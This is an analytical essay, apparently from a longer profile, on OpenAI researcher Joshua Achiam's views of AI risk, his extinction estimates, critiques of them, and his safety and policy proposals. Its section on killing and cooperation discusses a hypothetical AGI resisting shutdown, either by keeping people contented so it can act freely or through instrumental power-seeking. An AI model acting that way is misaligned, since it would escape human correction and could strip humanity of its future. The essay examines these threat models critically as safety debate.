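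*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which Achiam wrote with three OpenAI colleagues, explains why a small lead could still be decisive. The paper describes traps, in which a move looks attractive until one follows its consequences far enough. If a plan goes wrong only at the seventh step, a planner has to see seven steps ahead, rather than six, to avoid it. A little more compute could then suddenly open up options that didn't exist before. It is unclear how often this would happen outside games, because every extra step in a real plan adds uncertainty.

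### The international security paper

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and identified three ways AI could change relations between states. It could alter their ability to project force and deter attack, the resources that national power depends on, and how well they understand their rivals.

They illustrate the effect on deterrence with submarines. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve submarines is first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life.

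Tenfold is a lot to assume, and Achiam's own argument about bottlenecks counts against it, because someone has to build the sensors and try them at sea. But the illustration doesn't need tenfold. The paper's figures imply that the last submarine retires around 2080, fifty years after the speed-up begins. If science moves $k$ times as fast from 2030, the knowledge expected in 2080 arrives in the year

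$$2030 + \frac{50}{k}.$$

That is 2035 at ten times the speed, about 2042 at four times, and 2055 at twice. Even at twice the speed, 25 years of planned service would remain.

AI may not speed up this kind of science at all. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, researchers were using AI to pick out a hull's faint magnetic signal from noise and to look for superconductors that would make better detectors, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in those materials. The paper also quotes the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues use the year 2030 only as part of the illustration and decline to predict timelines, although Achiam publicly predicted AGI in "a couple of years" later the same month.

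On resources, they ask whether a country with ten times its rival's compute could make discoveries decisively faster. If AI improves gradually as compute grows, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because waiting would do it less harm than a war. If abilities arrive in sudden jumps, that country may fear a permanent disadvantage and strike first. They don't say which is more likely. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments believing that compute brings power, but the paper also warns that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

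The last pathway concerns secrets, some of which AI could uncover. It might infer what a cabinet decided in private from how its members usually behave, without any spy or leak. It might also rediscover technical knowledge that a government is hiding, as academic researchers did with public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had found years earlier and kept secret. But AI could make other secrets easier to keep. A discovery made inside a data centre may leave almost nothing for a rival to see, unlike a weapons programme that needs test ranges and thousands of staff.

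## How dangerous does Achiam think the change is, and what preparation does he call for?

Achiam believes AI could lead to human extinction, but he has put the chance of this happening soon at almost nothing. He worries more about accidents, malicious people and a society that adapts badly, and most of the preparation he calls for addresses those risks.

### Chaos or statistics

In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, an undated essay on his website, Achiam traces many disagreements about AI risk to two pictures of the future that people rarely spell out. He probably wrote it between January 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, the model underlying the image generator that made the essay's illustration, and 12 November 2022, when he linked to the essay in a Twitter thread.

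One picture comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two starting points grows exponentially,

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed. If the difference doubles every year, a nudge of one part in a million becomes as large as the whole system in 20 years. On this view, what people do about AI in a short window around now decides the entire future. If they get it right, they save all later life and joy. If they get it wrong, consciousness goes out and mindless machines turn the universe into paperclips.

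The other picture comes from statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. Nobody can track every air molecule in a room, but the pressure on the walls stays steady because the collisions average out. Achiam's equivalent is a future with many AIs, developed gradually, in which sudden jumps also average out. In this picture, catastrophe is unlikely, and things will most likely be fine if scientists as a community come to care about safety and ethics. Anyone's efforts today have only a small, unpredictable effect on the far future, so near-term problems deserve most of the attention.

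Achiam described his position as about 10 per cent chaos and 90 per cent statistics. But he warned that people could get things "really wrong" without immense care, and that bad decisions about how to bring AI into the world could do great harm or permanently prevent some of the benefits.

It isn't clear whether the 10 per cent is a probability or a way of saying that each picture is partly true. If it is a probability, it doesn't support putting near-term problems first. If work on long-term safety were worth a thousand times as much under the chaos view as under the statistical view, a 10 per cent chance that the chaos view is right would account for 99 per cent of the work's expected value.

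The statistical picture also depends on AIs making different mistakes. If $N$ AIs each make errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}.$$

With a million independent AIs, this is a thousandth of $\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.1, it never falls below about a third of $\sigma$, however many AIs there are. Copies of the same model, or models trained on the same data, will often fail in the same way. The real worries Achiam listed in the 2022 thread included AI systems running many things in ways nobody can explain and "creating correlated risk". Extinction doesn't average out either, because it only has to happen once.

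His farewell note of 8 July 2026 sounds much closer to the chaos view. According to Qin, who reported it in Chinese, Achiam wrote that humanity's future depends on every choice people make together about AGI and superintelligence. He added that everything hangs in the balance but, more importantly, everything is possible. He looked forward to a day when meeting everyone's basic needs is no longer a problem and people are embarrassed to have set the bar so low.

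Farewell notes tend to be dramatic, and translation may have changed the emphasis. The note also conflicts with the essay less than it seems to. In the essay, one person's efforts average out but a trend across the whole scientific community does not, and the note is about choices people make together. The line about everything hanging in the balance is harder to reconcile, because on the statistical view both the best and the worst outcomes stay within fairly narrow bounds.

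### One in a million

*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* includes the only estimates of extinction risk from Achiam that Mowshowitz could find. Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million, and within a hundred years at "much less than 100%". Mowshowitz interprets the ten-year period as ending in 2032. Achiam also wrote that anyone who puts the chance of AGI immediately and intentionally killing everyone at 5 to 10 per cent or more is "absolutely not thinking clearly".

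The estimate for the century gives very little information. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than Achiam, noted that his own estimate was consistent with it. He guessed that Achiam was tired of arguing with people who say 99 per cent.

The ten-year estimate is much more precise, and it is too low to follow from a belief that AGI will come late. Extinction after AGI is one way for everyone to die by 2032, so

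$$P(\text{extinction}) \ge P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{AGI}),$$

with every event dated to 2032 or earlier. If AGI by then was even 10 per cent likely, the chance of extinction given AGI can be at most one in 100,000. To allow a 5 per cent chance of extinction given AGI, Achiam would have needed to put AGI by 2032 at no more than one in 50,000. He can't have believed that in 2022, when he expected AGI within two decades and thought the groundwork would take about one. With the dates he gave in 2026, AGI is almost certain by 2032, and the same estimate would leave a risk of about one in a million given AGI.

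Some of the gap is because the estimate covers only human extinction by 2032. It excludes an AI that killed billions of people but not everyone, and one that took permanent control in 2031 and let humanity die out later. Mowshowitz grants that this makes the figure less crazy, but he still finds it alarming because he doesn't see how Achiam could be so sure that his whole way of thinking about the problem is right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2032 if Achiam's model of the future is badly mistaken. His estimate then requires the chance of such a mistake to be no more than one in 10,000, a level of confidence that is hard to justify about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

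The objection is strong enough to refute the one-in-a-million estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Someone could find that estimate absurd and still put extinction by 2032 at one in a thousand, fifty times lower than the bottom of the range Achiam mocked. He has also criticised complacency. In April 2023 he wrote that existential risk was real, even if unlikely, and that people should reduce it. In March 2024 he thought the debate had swung too far towards "everything is fine", and he called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible".

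### Killing, cooperation and accidents

The usual argument for expecting an AI to turn on people is that, whatever its goal, it can achieve more if it has extra resources and nobody can switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In the 2022 thread, Achiam accepted that an AGI might want to prevent people from shutting it down, but he thought it "egregiously silly" to assume that it would do so by murder. He argued that it could instead make people so happy that they wanted to help it. He expected humanity to survive but end up like the lotus-eaters of the *Odyssey*, who are too content to go home.

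Whether pleasing people is the easier course depends on how much the AI needs them. While people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI has good reason to keep them alive and friendly. Once robots can do that work, that reason weakens, and billions of contented people still take up land and energy. If an AI keeps people happy so that it can do as it likes, humanity may also have lost its future without anyone being killed. Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so Achiam's argument is a stronger case against extinction risk than against existential risk as a whole. He partly conceded this in the same thread, when he wrote that one person might see an existential risk where another saw a glorious utopia.

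In March 2023 Achiam questioned instrumental convergence. For any goal, such as having a cup of coffee on the table, there is a narrower goal that also specifies the exact movements for getting it there. An AI with the narrower goal gains nothing from extra money or power, because using them would require it to depart from those movements. He argued that nobody knew whether most possible goals were harmless in this way, and that the people most worried about AI had assumed an answer when they needed to investigate.

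Mowshowitz agrees that the harmless goals exist but doubts that they matter. People spend most of their lives on things they want only as a means to something else, and he expects an AI with any big task to do the same. He also thinks models have already shown this behaviour in tests. His argument is stronger than Achiam's, because an assistant is useful only if it can work out the steps itself. Achiam's point also undermines his own estimate. If nobody knows whether most goals lead an AI to seek power, it is hard to see how anyone could put the resulting risk at one in a million.

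Achiam gave another reason in April 2023, after the entrepreneur Joshua Browder announced that he had given an AI access to his bank account, credit report and email so it could run his finances. Achiam thought this showed why people and AIs were unlikely to fight over resources. "There just isn't a competition," he wrote, since people were so keen to collaborate. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that if everyone tells an AI to make money for them, the AIs will compete with one another on their owners' behalf. He sees no reason to expect that contest to end well for people.

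Achiam thinks researchers underrate the risk of accidents with obedient AI. People might ask a helpful AGI to solve a scientific problem without realising that the answer makes a terrible weapon possible. Achiam points out that even a well-meaning AI may not warn them, because it can't notice what it hasn't been told. A secret weapons programme could divide a project among several AIs so that none of them saw the whole. Mowshowitz considers this kind of risk obviously real, but he would happily accept it if everything else were under control.

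This is the most persuasive part of Achiam's view, since it doesn't depend on guessing what a machine will want. It also fits his remark that the "vulnerable world hypothesis" seemed true. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some inventions would devastate civilisation by default once anyone discovered them. Computer security is a milder and more immediate case. Achiam and Jaffee discussed state-sponsored hacking and what happens when AI finds security holes faster than people can patch them, which could happen without the AI rebelling.

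### Why he opposes stopping by force

People who think extinction likely often want to stop AGI from being built. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, argued for an international agreement against building it, which governments would enforce as a last resort by bombing data centres that broke the rules. Achiam said this was a direct call for violence and predicted that it would get AI researchers murdered. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that everyone who wants the police to arrest lawbreakers favours violence in the same sense, and that Achiam was spreading the idea he wanted to suppress.

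Ngo was right about the logic, because every treaty needs some means of enforcement. Achiam was worried about a separate question, how an angry reader might take such talk. But his low estimate of the risk would lead him to reject Yudkowsky's plan anyway, since few people would risk a war to remove a one-in-a-million danger. Achiam's own proposals assume that companies will keep building AGI.

### Hazard lists and rules for each field

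Achiam's oldest proposal, from March 2021, is hazard analysis. Engineers at a chemical plant, for example, use it to list each hazard with its likelihood and seriousness and decide what to do about the worst ones. Achiam counted himself among the people most worried about AI, but he called their wholesale rejection of such methods "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made.

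The method is concrete, and a company can start using it right away. Its weakness is that the list contains only what someone has thought of. Designers of a chemical plant can consult decades of accident reports, but there are none for AGI. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Achiam's June 2023 advice to discuss how likely particular scenarios are. He argues that in practice people add up the disasters they can imagine and assume that everything else turns out fine. He still considers ordinary engineering practice necessary but not sufficient, and allows that it might reveal problems serious enough to make a developer stop.

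In April 2023 Achiam called for more detailed preparation. He had argued that markets would freely give AI power over important decisions, so any plan that relied on keeping power away from it was "dead on arrival". He wanted researchers to learn how people make those decisions in each field, then write rules for AI to follow. An AI that manages money, for instance, would need limits that prevent a massive loss, and any AI would need a cap on how much it can spend on its own computing power and retraining. For every field, developers would build datasets and constraints and turn them into training objectives. He thought broad questions such as how to detect power-seeking were useless by comparison.

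These rules would supply the costs and limits that must be specified before using constrained policy optimization, the method from his early research. By December 2023 he was more hopeful because alignment researchers had begun to talk about writing specifications.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone will want to buy the result. To him, the plan seems to assume separate AIs with narrow, well-defined jobs, while customers want one general agent that can handle a vague request. Achiam's own argument about markets supports this objection, because if businesses choose whichever AI needs the least supervision, they will tend to avoid one that keeps stopping at its limits. A bank might accept the limits anyway because a regulator can fine it, but no regulator oversees a person who wants an AI to run their life. Some authority would therefore have to impose the rules, and Achiam did not name one.

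### Safety as a negotiation

By late 2023 Achiam was putting more emphasis on the public's role. In a thread defending Altman, whom OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated that month, Achiam (2023) wrote that "safety is a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk". In his view, no single level of risk separates safe from unsafe. He counted everyone AI affects as a stakeholder and argued that people can take part only if they know the negotiation is happening. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success.

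Achiam used to think that safety had to come before release. In 2019 he firmly opposed selling AI and thought researchers should remove most of the danger from AGI before anyone used it for almost anything. In 2020 he told Sam Altman in front of colleagues that releasing a product was a terrible idea. But he didn't know how to give everyone the say they deserved in a technology that only a few people understood. OpenAI's public releases, especially ChatGPT, persuaded him that when millions of people use a model, developers learn a great deal about safety and the public joins the debate.

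Releasing a product reveals harms that appear quickly and can be repaired, such as bad medical advice. It helps much less with irreversible harms, because there is no second round of negotiation. Achiam also took the wide everyday use of AI as a sign that the public roughly agreed it was safe enough. But people who use a chatbot for homework have accepted the risks of that chatbot, not of whatever its maker builds next, and people who don't use it haven't agreed to either.

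In February 2026, Achiam again called for public agreement on acceptable risk, but he still proposed no vote, assembly or regulator to produce it.

### Safety nets, access and off-ramps

At the February event, Achiam asked whether markets could adapt quickly enough when AI makes old ways of working obsolete. According to OpenAI's transcript, he said he thinks society should create new kinds of social safety net or expand existing ones. He didn't say how much they would pay, who would fund them, or what would trigger the payments.

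He was right to connect the need to the pace of change. If a share $d$ of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take $T$ years on average to find new ones, the share out of work at any time is roughly

$$s = dT.$$

If 2 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year and take six months to find another, the share out of work at any time, $s$, is 1 per cent. If 10 per cent lose their jobs each year and take two years to find another, $s$ is 20 per cent. To replace half of their lost wages, the state would have to take about 0.5 per cent of everyone else's pay in the milder case and 12.5 per cent in the harsher one. These figures are invented, and automation would also create wealth that governments could tax. But a scheme built for the milder case would run out of money in the harsher one, so anyone making a serious proposal has to say which case it is for.

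His other remedy for workers is wide access to AI and the skill to use it, which he called a big piece of resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt. This is practical, because schools and libraries could teach people to use AI now. It helps people whose work AI makes more valuable, but does little for those whose employers no longer need a person to do the work. And if every translator has the same tool, none of them gains an edge over the others. The advice also suits OpenAI, which sells access to AI. His call for safety nets is better evidence of his own views, because they could well mean higher taxes on companies like his.

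Achiam wants research on de-escalation between countries, like that of the 1950s and 1960s. "We need off ramps," he told the audience. As nuclear weapons and missiles improved in those decades, strategists had to work out both how to win a conflict and how to keep a crisis from growing. One practical result was the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Achiam sees a similar danger if one country pulls far ahead in computing power and its rivals feel threatened.

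Achiam didn't describe any off-ramps, but it is reasonable to ask for a research programme before anyone knows the answers, and he, Pruet and colleagues had begun to identify the dangers in their paper. The new problem may be harder than counting missiles, because so little of what happens in a data centre is visible from outside. In its written summary of the event, OpenAI drew a different lesson from his remarks, stressing investment in computing capacity as a foundation of national power and global stability. Achiam had warned that too large a lead could itself look like a threat, so a government that took the summary as advice could need the off-ramps sooner.
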